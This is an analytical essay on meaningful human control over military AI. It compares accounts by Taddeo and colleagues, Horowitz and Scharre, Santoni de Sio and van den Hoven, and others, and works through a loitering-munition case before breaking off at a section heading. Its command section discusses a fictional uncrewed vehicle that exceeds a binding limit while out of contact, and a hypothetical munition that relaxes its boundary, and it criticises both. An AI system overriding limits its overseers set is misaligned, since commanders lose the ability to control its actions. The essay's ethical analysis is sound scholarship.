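# Meaningful human control over military AI, and when its absence makes use unwarranted

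## The principle of meaningful human control in defence AI

Meaningful human control is an ethical principle for the military use of artificial intelligence. It requires people to stay involved enough to keep an AI system's effects within what they intended, to notice failures, and to intervene in time. Campaigners first proposed it for weapons that choose their own targets, and ethicists have since extended it to military software that does not fire weapons.

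Loitering munitions illustrate the concern about human control. These small armed drones circle over an area until they have something to attack, then dive. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that they usually operate with human approval, but cites reports that the Ukrainian army uses some that release force without approval in the final stage. Suppose an operator picks out a military truck and leaves the final approach to the drone. A bus then pulls up alongside, but the drone keeps going, even though the operator's decision was sound only when it was made. Whether anyone still has control depends on practical matters, such as whether the operator can still see the scene and whether an abort command would arrive in time.

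Under the principle, people may use such a system only if someone keeps enough control to catch a change like this one. The amount required can vary with the risk, but human involvement below a certain minimum does not count as control. "Fire and forget" use, in which people release or switch on a system and then neither monitor it nor have any way of stopping it, falls below that minimum. *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) gave the principle its fullest statement for defence AI in general.

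### Basic terms and the law of war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, but governments disagree about it. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions, some of which are oddly restrictive. A Chinese definition of 2018 lists "impossibility for termination" among the basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, which excludes any weapon that can be switched off. The British definition of the same year required a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard object, roughly, that a government can promise never to build weapons like these without giving anything up.

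Autonomy can also be a setting. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that users of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone can turn its autonomous functions on and off. Blanchard, another witness at the session, said that a UN report had named the Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon in use, but that it was unclear whether anyone had run it in autonomous mode.

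Decision-support systems recommend targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Taddeo and colleagues mention STARTLE, which monitors and assesses threats for the Royal Navy, and ATLAS, which helps US soldiers identify threats and ranks potential targets. Reichberg and Syse (2024), in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, likewise distinguish machines that issue targeting recommendations from machines to which people delegate the decision. This distinction is not always easy to maintain. Lord Houghton, a career soldier who sat on the Lords committee, separated informing a decision, making it and carrying it out. He observed that AI already does all three in the self-defence of a ship, because the target is simple to recognise and there is hardly any time to respond.

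Military writers describe a human's position in relation to a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop supervises and can stop the system, and a person out of the loop can do neither. The Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships engages incoming missiles without waiting for approval, but a crew that watches it and can switch it off is on the loop. These labels give only a person's position, and someone can be in or on the loop without doing anything useful there. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) argued to delegates at UN weapons talks that a human who presses "fire" because a computer gives the cue, with no real awareness of the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

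The legal background is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the foreseeable harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. The rule of precautions requires attackers to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where they can, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is the closest thing in the law to meaningful human control, because nobody can suspend an attack they no longer control. In the case of the truck and the bus, the operator may have followed every rule when deciding to attack and still be unable to cancel the attack ten seconds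 later.

### From individual attacks to defence AI in general

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a legal demand by Article 36, a small British campaign group. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) made the group's earlier call for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots part of a broader call for a positive obligation in international law to keep "individual attacks" under meaningful human control. That November, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group asked at what point human control over a weapons system ceases to be meaningful, a question that anyone who wants a minimum level of control has to answer.

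The idea caught on quickly and became a major theme in May 2014, when the states party to that convention, a UN treaty on particular kinds of weapon, first met to discuss autonomous weapons. Eighty-seven countries sent delegations. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, five European states strongly supported a requirement for human control over individual attacks. But people soon began using the phrase without mentioning individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that people might now mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that different actors had adopted the phrase and used it in different ways.

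Some now think the phrase "meaningful human control" has done harm. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), it is a major reason why more than a dozen years of talks have not produced agreement on common measures for autonomous weapons. The UN draft texts now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

Once the phrase no longer referred to attacks, it could be applied to systems other than weapons. Taddeo and colleagues support this wider use by quoting Boardman and Butcher, who argued in 2019 that military systems must work safely in settings their designers can hardly predict, and must cope with failure in situations that call for complex judgements about law and risk. Very little of that reasoning is specific to weapons. An AI system that defends a network or reroutes fuel and ammunition also meets conditions its designers did not foresee.

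When Taddeo and colleagues wrote, the only principles a defence institution had published specifically for defence AI were those of the US Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon. The Board's principle of "governable" AI called for systems that humans or automated mechanisms could disengage or deactivate if the systems showed unintended behaviour. Taddeo and colleagues thought this was a step in the right direction, but that it didn't specify what form control should take, how people should exercise it, or what the minimum acceptable level was.

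### The five principles of 2021

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard were academics at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their co-authors, David McNeish and Elizabeth Edgar, worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence. Dstl funded Taddeo's and Blanchard's fellowships, and British defence research money paid for the underlying work, although the article carries a notice that it does not represent the ministry's views. Taddeo later described this funding to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee as "a clear, but not secret, conflict of interest". Ministry funding might be expected to favour a permissive principle, and this one does allow less control when the risk is low, but its minimum level of control would bind the ministry too.

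The authors sort defence AI by the purpose of its use and not by its technical function, on the ground that people can easily turn the same software to a new purpose. They distinguish three purposes:

- Sustainment and support covers back-office work, logistics, and the security of the infrastructure and communications that defence relies on.
- Adversarial and non-kinetic uses act against an opponent without physical force, from countering cyber-attacks to offensive cyber operations.
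- Adversarial and kinetic uses bring AI into combat, from software that helps identify targets to lethal autonomous weapons.

Ethical problems accumulate down this list because each category must meet the requirements of the earlier ones as well as its own. Decision-support systems are easy to misclassify because their category depends on what they recommend. Software that recommends how to distribute spare parts belongs with support, but software that recommends bombing targets is kinetic, even if a person makes every decision.

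The article then sets out five principles. Uses of AI must be justified and overridable, meaning that an institution should weigh the risks and benefits before turning to AI and be able to reverse that choice. Systems and processes must be just and transparent. Humans alone bear moral responsibility for what the systems do. There must be meaningful human control. Systems must be reliable, which in this article includes monitoring throughout deployment as well as testing beforehand. The other principles cover some of what people often expect human control to cover. The fourth principle is about stopping a running system, which may take seconds, whereas overriding the decision to rely on AI at all is a management act that could take months and falls under the first.

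### What the control principle requires

Taddeo and colleagues argue that because humans are responsible for the outcomes, any deployment of AI should include meaningful forms of human control. This control should limit the risk that outcomes depart from the original intent, allow people to identify mistakes and unintended consequences promptly, and ensure that they can intervene in the system or deactivate it in time. An unintended consequence here is any effect that those who decided to use the system did not aim for. Being able to identify a problem does not guarantee being able to intervene, or the reverse. An operator needs both a live picture to see that a bus has arrived and an abort command to respond.

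The paper accepts that control is "dynamic, multidimensional and situation-dependent", a description that could easily let almost anything count as control. To prevent this, the paper insists that the principle works only if it defines "a lower threshold below which control is so minimal to become irrelevant". It then describes two ways of implementing the principle.

The minimal version requires a human on the loop who understands how the system functions and what its use implies, and who can "unplug" it in a timely and effective way. A supervisor must meet all of these conditions, so one who understands the system but stops it too late does not meet the standard, nor does one who can stop it effectively but doesn't know when to do so.

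In the maximal version, the people in charge combine technical, legal and ethical training, so that their decision to let the system work takes in every relevant dimension and is more than "a mere vetting of the system". This version raises the standard by improving what the responsible people know, but does not require a person to approve each action. A system could therefore satisfy it while acting much faster than anyone could approve its actions.

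The principle, they write, "does not admit fire and forget uses" of AI, because it treats control as something people can adjust according to a rigorous assessment of the risk of unintended consequences and the damage these might do to national defence and international stability. This reason does not support the conclusion by itself, because if control may decrease with risk, it could fall to zero when the risk is tiny. The minimum level of control set out in the preceding paragraph of their article is what excludes fire-and-forget use. Risk assessment determines only how much control is needed above that minimum.

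Under the last clause, the use of AI is "ethically unwarranted" where "even lower levels of meaningful control cannot be complemented with these assessments". On the most natural reading, an institution may settle for a low level of control only if a rigorous assessment shows that this level is enough. Suppose a military unit wants to run a network-defence tool overnight with one supervisor. Even if the supervisor understands the tool and can shut it down, the arrangement would be unwarranted if nobody had worked out what the tool might do to connected civilian systems.

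Put as an argument, the principle runs as follows.

1. AI systems in defence can have effects that the people who chose to use them did not intend, and nobody can exclude such effects in advance.
2. Humans alone are morally responsible for the outcomes of these systems.
3. People who bear this responsibility must therefore keep control: they must be able to hold outcomes to what they intended, notice departures promptly, and intervene in time.
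4. The amount of control they need may vary with a rigorous assessment of the risk of unintended consequences, including harm to national defence and international stability.
5. Whatever the assessment shows, control has a floor: a person on the loop who understands the system and can deactivate it in time.
6. Fire-and-forget use leaves nobody in that position, so it falls below the floor.
7. A low level of control without a risk assessment to support it has no justification, even if it is above the floor.
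8. Conclusion: the use of an AI system in defence is ethically unwarranted if it is fire-and-forget, or if control is low and no rigorous risk assessment supports that level.

Most of this stays close to the text. The claim about unintended effects comes from elsewhere in the article, which cites AI's ability to learn and the limited predictability of its results. The step about missing assessments is an interpretation of an awkward sentence. A stricter reading would bar any use whose risks nobody can assess, however closely people supervise it.

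Under the 2021 principle, using a system without meaningful human control is unjustified whether or not it causes harm. During the Lords hearing, Lord Fairfax suggested that "if you have a good outcome, no one is going to complain", and that people ask about human involvement only after a bad one. The principle gives grounds for complaint in both cases. If the bus in the example happens to drive off a second before impact, the operator was lucky, but the use was still unjustified.

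### Kinetic uses and Taddeo's book

Taddeo and colleagues say twice that their five principles cover support uses and adversarial non-kinetic uses, and that a second stage of the research would address kinetic uses. Although Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for weapons, anyone who invokes the 2021 principle against an autonomous weapon or targeting software is applying it outside its stated scope. Taddeo and colleagues do hold that kinetic uses inherit the requirements of the other categories, so these uses must meet at least the same demands for control. But that is only a minimum, and it does not settle whether one informed person with an off switch is enough when the system kills.

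Taddeo was firmer about this in evidence to the Lords in April 2023. Asked whether weapons should have a built-in means of neutralising them, Taddeo called a kill switch "crucial" and said that a human must by default be able to stop the machine. Taddeo also observed that nobody can intervene with some weapons after deployment. Such weapons look unwarranted under the minimum set in 2021. Yet Taddeo denied being dogmatically opposed to autonomous weapons and argued that the risk depends heavily on the surroundings, since an autonomous system would encounter far fewer things that could confuse it in submarine warfare than in a Ukrainian city.

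Taddeo's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Oxford University Press, 2024) treats the subject more fully. Its second chapter covers ethical principles, and its last three cover the kinetic uses that the article had left for later. In a 2026 review for Modern Diplomacy, also titled *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Iraj Abid describes the book as keeping the three purposes and building on the principles in two directions.

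Taddeo holds that principles such as human control are too general to guide practice on their own, and proposes a method for applying them throughout a system's life, from procurement to retirement. In *From AI ethics principles to practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) assign this work to an independent ethics board with members from different interested groups, which would turn the principles into specific criteria. Covering the system's whole life helps preserve human control, because an off switch that worked at purchase may be useless after several software updates and a change of crew.

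The other direction concerns weapons, where the book goes beyond the article. Taddeo considers what the review calls a "moral gambit", in which the people who use an autonomous weapon accept responsibility for all its outcomes, including unintended ones. On Abid's account, Taddeo finds that this may be acceptable for non-lethal systems but is impermissible for lethal ones, where it amounts to gambling with human lives and violates the principle of distinction. The book's objection to lethal autonomous weapons therefore holds even when their users accept responsibility, whereas the 2021 principle, taken alone, could suggest that any system is acceptable once people supervise it well enough and have assessed its risks.

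In an interview about the book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Taddeo and Sutcliffe, 2025), Taddeo again sets the floor at whether people can unplug a system in time once they realise it is making a mistake. She adds that staff must be trained to recognise the mistake, and that their institution must allow them enough time and autonomy to act. These additions make the floor considerably harder to meet, since a junior operator may understand the system and have the switch but still not dare to use it. Taddeo concedes that control is "very hard to define", especially for mixed teams of humans and machines, and that the concept needs more work.

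## What makes human control meaningful

Like Taddeo, other writers find control hard to define, but most agree with Roff and Moyes that a person who merely fires on a machine's cue does not have it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, picture this person in a room, pressing a button to fire a weapon every time a light comes on. The other extreme is a soldier who kills an enemy with a sword. Nearly all modern weapons fall between these extremes, and writers disagree about how much of the sword fighter's control people have to keep.

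### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre, who wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared what campaigners demanded with how soldiers already use weapons. They concluded that meaningful control has three components:

- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
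- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people control its use effectively.

The requirement for information is deliberately modest. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars who want limits on military robots, had gone much further, asking that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have fought without perfect live knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back. They think a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range is clearly in control, even though the pilot may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. If almost no act of war has ever met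 a definition of control, that definition cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons.

They therefore accept that people can have effective control over weapons they cannot recall after launch, because a trained operator who knows how the weapon behaves and where it fails can use it appropriately. This contradicts the 2021 principle.

Their appeal to history works well against the demand for full awareness but less well against the demand for an abort command. A rock lands a second or two after someone throws it, so the thrower's view of the scene is still accurate. A munition that circles for two hours before selecting a target acts on what its operator knew two hours earlier. Most older weapons that nobody could call off had no such delay. Landmines did, and most states have renounced the anti-personnel kind.

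### Tracking and tracing

An operator can be well informed about a target and still launch a weapon that responds to the wrong features of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) focus on this problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to rescue someone fails the first condition, and a person acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process and adapt the two conditions to it, calling them "tracking" and "tracing".

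Under the tracking condition, the whole system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor to find out whether children are at a target. The sensor tracks their presence only if two things are true:

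1. If children were there, the sensor would report them.
2. If no children were there, the sensor would not report any.

A correct report does not show that a system is responding to what its users care about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but only by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. They also cite a British naval defence system that, on their account, classed an incoming Argentine Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands War because allies normally used that type. The system identified the type of missile, but its commanders cared about who had fired it.

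Tracking requires the system to detect the children and to hold its fire if their presence removes the commander's reason to attack. No machine will do this every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

The tracing condition requires that what the system does lead back to at least one person among those who design, program, deploy or operate it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They need not be present when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

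Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding, which makes it harder to satisfy than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly where a weapon fails but assume that soldiers will make the moral decisions about its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Everyone acts in good faith, and the organisation's members together have all the necessary knowledge. The weapon is still outside meaningful human control, although an organisation chart would not show this.

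### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

A weapon that recognises very little can still be under control if it operates where recognition hardly matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists but may be under control on a road that keeps them out. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) develop a similar idea for weapons in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. In their view, the core problem is that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its users do not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Users can compensate by limiting the weapon, controlling its surroundings and supervising it.

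Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, how far and how long it may travel, and how much damage it can do. They can also make it return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or strays outside its area. A narrow target description helps only as long as it matches what is lawful to attack. "Tank" is a fairly safe category, but some kinds of vehicle carry soldiers at some times and civilians at others. Control of the surroundings means keeping civilians away, for example with exclusion zones, physical barriers and warnings.

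The degree of human supervision varies. Users may choose every target themselves, pick from a list the machine supplies, approve a target the machine has selected, or only be able to veto its attacks. Boulanin and colleagues warn that users who pick or approve targets can end up rubber-stamping the machine's choices, and that a weapon that appears to be remote-controlled is then in effect autonomous. The delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response also matters, since it can range from milliseconds to minutes.

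The overall test is whether users have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the particular place and exercise judgement and intent in the particular attack. Boulanin and colleagues expect that most situations will call for all three kinds of measure, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, sailors under attack from many missiles cannot assess each target in time, so the weapon and its surroundings need tighter limits instead. Weapons aimed at people leave much less room for such trade-offs, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment, and limiting where the weapon is used does not account for that. For these weapons, Boulanin and colleagues think some human supervision, or even approval of each attack, is likely to be necessary in all circumstances.

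Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, searched official statements, policy papers and academic articles from 2013 to 2021 for shared features and identified five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Awareness begins with a thorough understanding of the weapon. Weaponeering is the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target, and context control means managing the conditions in which the weapon operates. Predictability and accountability look like results of doing the other three well. One of the journal's referees read Kwik's article as treating them as goals of control, not parts of it. That reading seems right, because a machine that fires every day at noon is perfectly predictable even if nobody can control it.

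Boardman and Butcher (2019), whom Taddeo and colleagues quote, write of "appropriate" control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that Boardman and Butcher define this as people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system, so that they can achieve the results they want or reduce harm, now or later. This definition suits a logistics program as well as a missile, so it is a natural basis for a principle covering all of defence. But the word "appropriate" does not specify what the amount of control should depend on, so that has to come from elsewhere, such as the law or a risk assessment.

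### Control across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar on whose articles Boulanin and colleagues draw, points out that armed forces spread control over a targeting process with many steps and many people, rather than leaving it to one operator with one weapon. In an example from Horowitz and Scharre, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may settle on a fixed target long before a pilot takes off, and the pilot then finds it using only what sensors and computers display. An observer who looked only at the cockpit might think this pilot had little more control than the person at the button, but would miss the planning, where people exercised most of the judgement.

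People at each stage control different things. Designers decide whether a weapon has an abort command, how long it can fly and which signals it recognises, but they don't know where it will be used. Testers can measure how often it confuses one signal with another, but only in the situations they think to test. Planners choose the area, the hours and the kind of target, but their information starts going out of date as soon as they finish. The commander who orders the launch can compare the plan with the latest picture and call off the attack. After launch, only someone with a live view and a working link can respond to anything new. A review afterwards may improve later attacks but cannot undo a mistaken strike.

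Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two opposing views on how far care at an early stage can replace control at a late one. Roorda holds that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if nobody is involved in the attack itself, because they will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and are plainly to blame if they use it elsewhere. Asaro holds that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

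Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but doubt that present procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure that requires a general to consider all of this does not ensure that the general can.

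Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use, where users judge a specific attack. The decision to launch is itself part of use, and they allow that in some narrow circumstances nobody need supervise the weapon afterwards. But they reject the idea that good engineering and a legal review could relieve the user of judgement. Designers and reviewers cannot make that judgement for the user because they do not have the facts about the particular attack.

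When control is spread over many people, each of them can object but can also assume that somebody else has already checked. The tracing condition helps because it requires an organisation to name a person who understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

### A loitering munition sent against radars

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars in a stretch of desert twenty kilometres square. The commander launches a munition that circles for up to two hours, scans for signals that match a stored list of military radars, and dives on the first match. It destroys itself if time runs out or it leaves the area. The commander has trained with it, knows the test results, and has seen that morning's aerial photographs, which show no civilians and one abandoned village. Once in the air, the munition has no communication link to anyone. Eighty minutes after launch,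 families fleeing the fighting reach the village and stop beside a radar truck.

None of the authors judged this exact case, so the verdicts below are inferences from the conditions they set. The last column covers the same case, except that an operator has live video and an abort command.

| Account | No link after launch | Live video and an abort command |
|---|---|---|
| Taddeo and colleagues | Not under control | Under control if the supervisor understands the munition and can stop it in time |
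| Horowitz and Scharre | Under control | Under control |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Under control only if something keeps civilians away | Under control if the operator would see the families and abort |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Probably not for two hours, but possibly for a short flight over a closed area | Under control if the link is fast and the munition has a safe response to jamming |
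| Boardman and Butcher | Doubtful, because nobody can act on the families' arrival | Under control if the operator has time to make an informed choice |

Horowitz and Scharre are the most permissive because they judge control by what people knew when they decided. The commander understood the weapon and had good reason to think the attack was lawful. If the families die, their deaths are a terrible accident in an attack that was under control. Their verdict would be different if the commander had skipped the photographs or heard that refugees were heading for the village.

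On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the problem is tracking. The munition responds to radar signals, but the commander wants to destroy radars without killing bystanders, and the munition would dive whether or not the families were there. A patrol that turned the families back would solve this without any change to the munition. Tracing is not a problem as long as the commander knows that the munition cannot detect people and accepts the blame for what it does.

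A commander who did not care about the families would also have control, because the munition's behavior would match that commander's reasons perfectly. This result is odd, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and conclude that the attack is under meaningful human control and that the commander is clearly culpable. On their view, control is necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. This matters when applying the 2021 principle, because an institution that proves it had control has not shown that it was right to use the system.

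Boulanin and colleagues offer the commander the most practical help. Because radars are objects, not people, the munition might not need a supervisor if other limits were tight enough. But a two-hour flight is long, and nobody is guarding the village. The commander could shorten the flight to twenty minutes, redraw the boundary to exclude the village, or post a drone to watch the road. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a similar test based on time, geography and discernment. Here, those are two hours, four hundred square kilometres, and a sensor that can recognise a radar but cannot tell an empty village from an occupied one. Kwik's five elements would organise the same facts without producing a verdict. The referee who admired Kwik's article also remarked that Kwik was very reluctant to express an opinion on the real controversies.

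Adding a communications link only partly solves the problem, because the enemy can jam it. If the munition continues its attack after losing contact, jamming makes it unsupervised again. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat it by jamming alone. A commander who takes the 2021 floor seriously would have to choose the abort setting and accept the military disadvantage.

These verdicts reflect a disagreement about whether control applies to a decision or to the whole period in which a weapon can still do harm. The disagreement hardly matters for a munition that flies for one minute over empty sea, but Horowitz and Scharre's position is much harder to defend for the two-hour flight. Their own standard is that people should have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and eighty minutes after launch the commander no longer has that information.

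### The charge of vagueness

Many lawyers and philosophers complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide anyone. Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, call the notion relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice. According to Liu and Xu, the philosopher Robbins (2024) finds no universally accepted definition and analyzes the phrase word by word. On this analysis, "control" covers many different ways of directing a machine, and "meaningful" stands for whatever people need in order to regulate the machine and accept moral responsibility for it. Governments that want opposite things can all endorse a phrase like that. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seems to resolve the issue but leads to bad policy.

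Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reply that the ambiguity is constructive because it helps people with different views talk to each other, but they do not think the phrase can stay ambiguous. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they observe that international consensus ends at the question of what control requires, and they treat the phrase as a placeholder to be filled with more precise content. The defence of ambiguity is less persuasive after more than a decade of talks than it was in 2014, and it never helped engineers decide how long a munition may circle.

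Critics who call "meaningful human control" vague often mistake disagreement for vagueness. Horowitz and Scharre think that a weapon nobody can recall may be under meaningful control, and Taddeo and colleagues disagree. Both positions are clear, and a new phrase would not reconcile them. There is also more agreement than the critics imply. Nobody in this debate thinks that being at the button is enough to give a person control, and nobody would accept a crew launching the radar munition over a city without knowing which signals it attacks.

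The law of war already relies on inexact terms. Soldiers and courts have to judge whether civilian harm is "excessive", a term no more exact than "meaningful". Existing law also limits how weakly "meaningful human control" can be read, because human involvement cannot be enough if it leaves attackers unable to tell whether a target is military. The objection that the phrase is too vague does succeed against a treaty or policy that uses it without setting conditions.

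### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that "control" is the wrong word. They define meaningful human control broadly as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Deploying autonomous machines and then restricting them in this way seems paradoxical to them. Close supervision slows decisions and depends on communication links that the enemy will attack.

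Under mission command, a doctrine with Prussian roots that NATO has adopted, a commander sets out the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves human subordinates to work out how to achieve the result. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines similarly. They use the phrase "meaningful human command", which Devitt introduced in 2023 with a proposal for advance instructions modelled on the ones patients leave for their doctors, but they tie it to mission command. They name three main requirements: the machine must be autonomous enough to interpret a commander's intent and plan around it, its designers must follow ethical principles, and commander and machine must communicate well in both directions.

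Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional rescue. An uncrewed ground vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, the way round adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message does not get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the message arrives. They present the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

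The vehicle exceeded a limit that was supposed to bind it, though few people would object to a slightly longer drive that might save a life. The example looks very different with the radar munition in its place. Suppose the commander has drawn the boundary to leave out the village, the link is down, and a radar switches on just beyond the line. If the munition relaxes its boundary for the sake of the larger mission, it does what the boundary was meant to prevent. Supporters of command could answer that the commander should mark some limits as absolute. That would work, but those limits would be the same as the ones Boulanin and colleagues place on a weapon, which they already count as control.

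The comparison with human subordinates has other weaknesses. Mission command relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot trust anyone, so the commander's confidence in the machine has to replace it. Bunker had earlier given a mixed answer on whether machines can work from a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues change the answer to yes, but they rely heavily on an invented rescue in which they stipulate that the vehicle understands its orders. They also argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because a hierarchy of people makes the decisions that lead to deployment. A chain of command identifies who must answer for an attack, but it does not guarantee that this person understood the weapon, which tracing requires.

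Their criticism is fair against anyone who wants constant supervision, as the robot arms control scholars did in 2014. It is much weaker against Boulanin and colleagues or Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who all allow people to exercise control through limits they set beforehand. The 2021 principle is more vulnerable, because nobody could have stopped the vehicle while it was out of contact. For those minutes it was below the minimum level of control, even though the commander had no safer way to get the soldier to surgery. Taddeo and colleagues could reply that losing a link is different from planning to do without one. But if the enemy jams communications every day, a commander who sends the vehicle out knows that it may well have to operate without a link.

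## Why human control is thought to be morally required

The rescue vehicle harmed no one during the few minutes when nobody could reach it. Whether anything was wrong in those minutes depends on why people ought to keep control. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) separates contingent worries about autonomous weapons, such as their unchecked spread, from the stronger claim that using them is wrong in principle. Arguments for human control divide similarly. If control matters only because it prevents harm, people will need less of it as machines become safer. But many writers think that people also owe human control to those a system may hurt or kill, however well it is engineered.

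### Responsibility

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the rule that people are responsible only for what they can control. Manufacturers specify in a manual what a machine will do. Operators who follow the manual are responsible for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as the manual specifies, the manufacturer is responsible. Machines that keep learning after delivery upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the firm a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

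*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. It imagines an armed aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that recognizes that a column of soldiers is surrendering but bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the risk, and blaming them for what a learning system later does would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander is a better candidate, since officers who order artillery fire already answer for shells that land off target, but holding the commander responsible becomes less fair the more the weapon itself chooses its targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and a machine that could suffer would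 deserve the same concern as a soldier, so there would be no point in sending it to die in a soldier's place.

As a case for human control, the argument runs as follows.

1. People may use a method of war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can justly bear responsibility for what they could neither control nor predict.
3. If an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, nobody controls or can predict whom it will kill.
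4. The weapon cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. People may therefore use such a weapon only if they keep enough control to be responsible for what it does.

Sparrow argues that respect for the people killed in war requires that someone be responsible for their deaths. On this view, killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Sparrow accepts that an occasional accident may be nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

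The argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow wrote that the "fire and forget" weapons of the time raised no ethical questions beyond those that other long-range weapons raise. The radar munition, which only matches signals to a list, probably belongs with them, in which case condemning it requires a different argument.

### Along the chain of command or across the network

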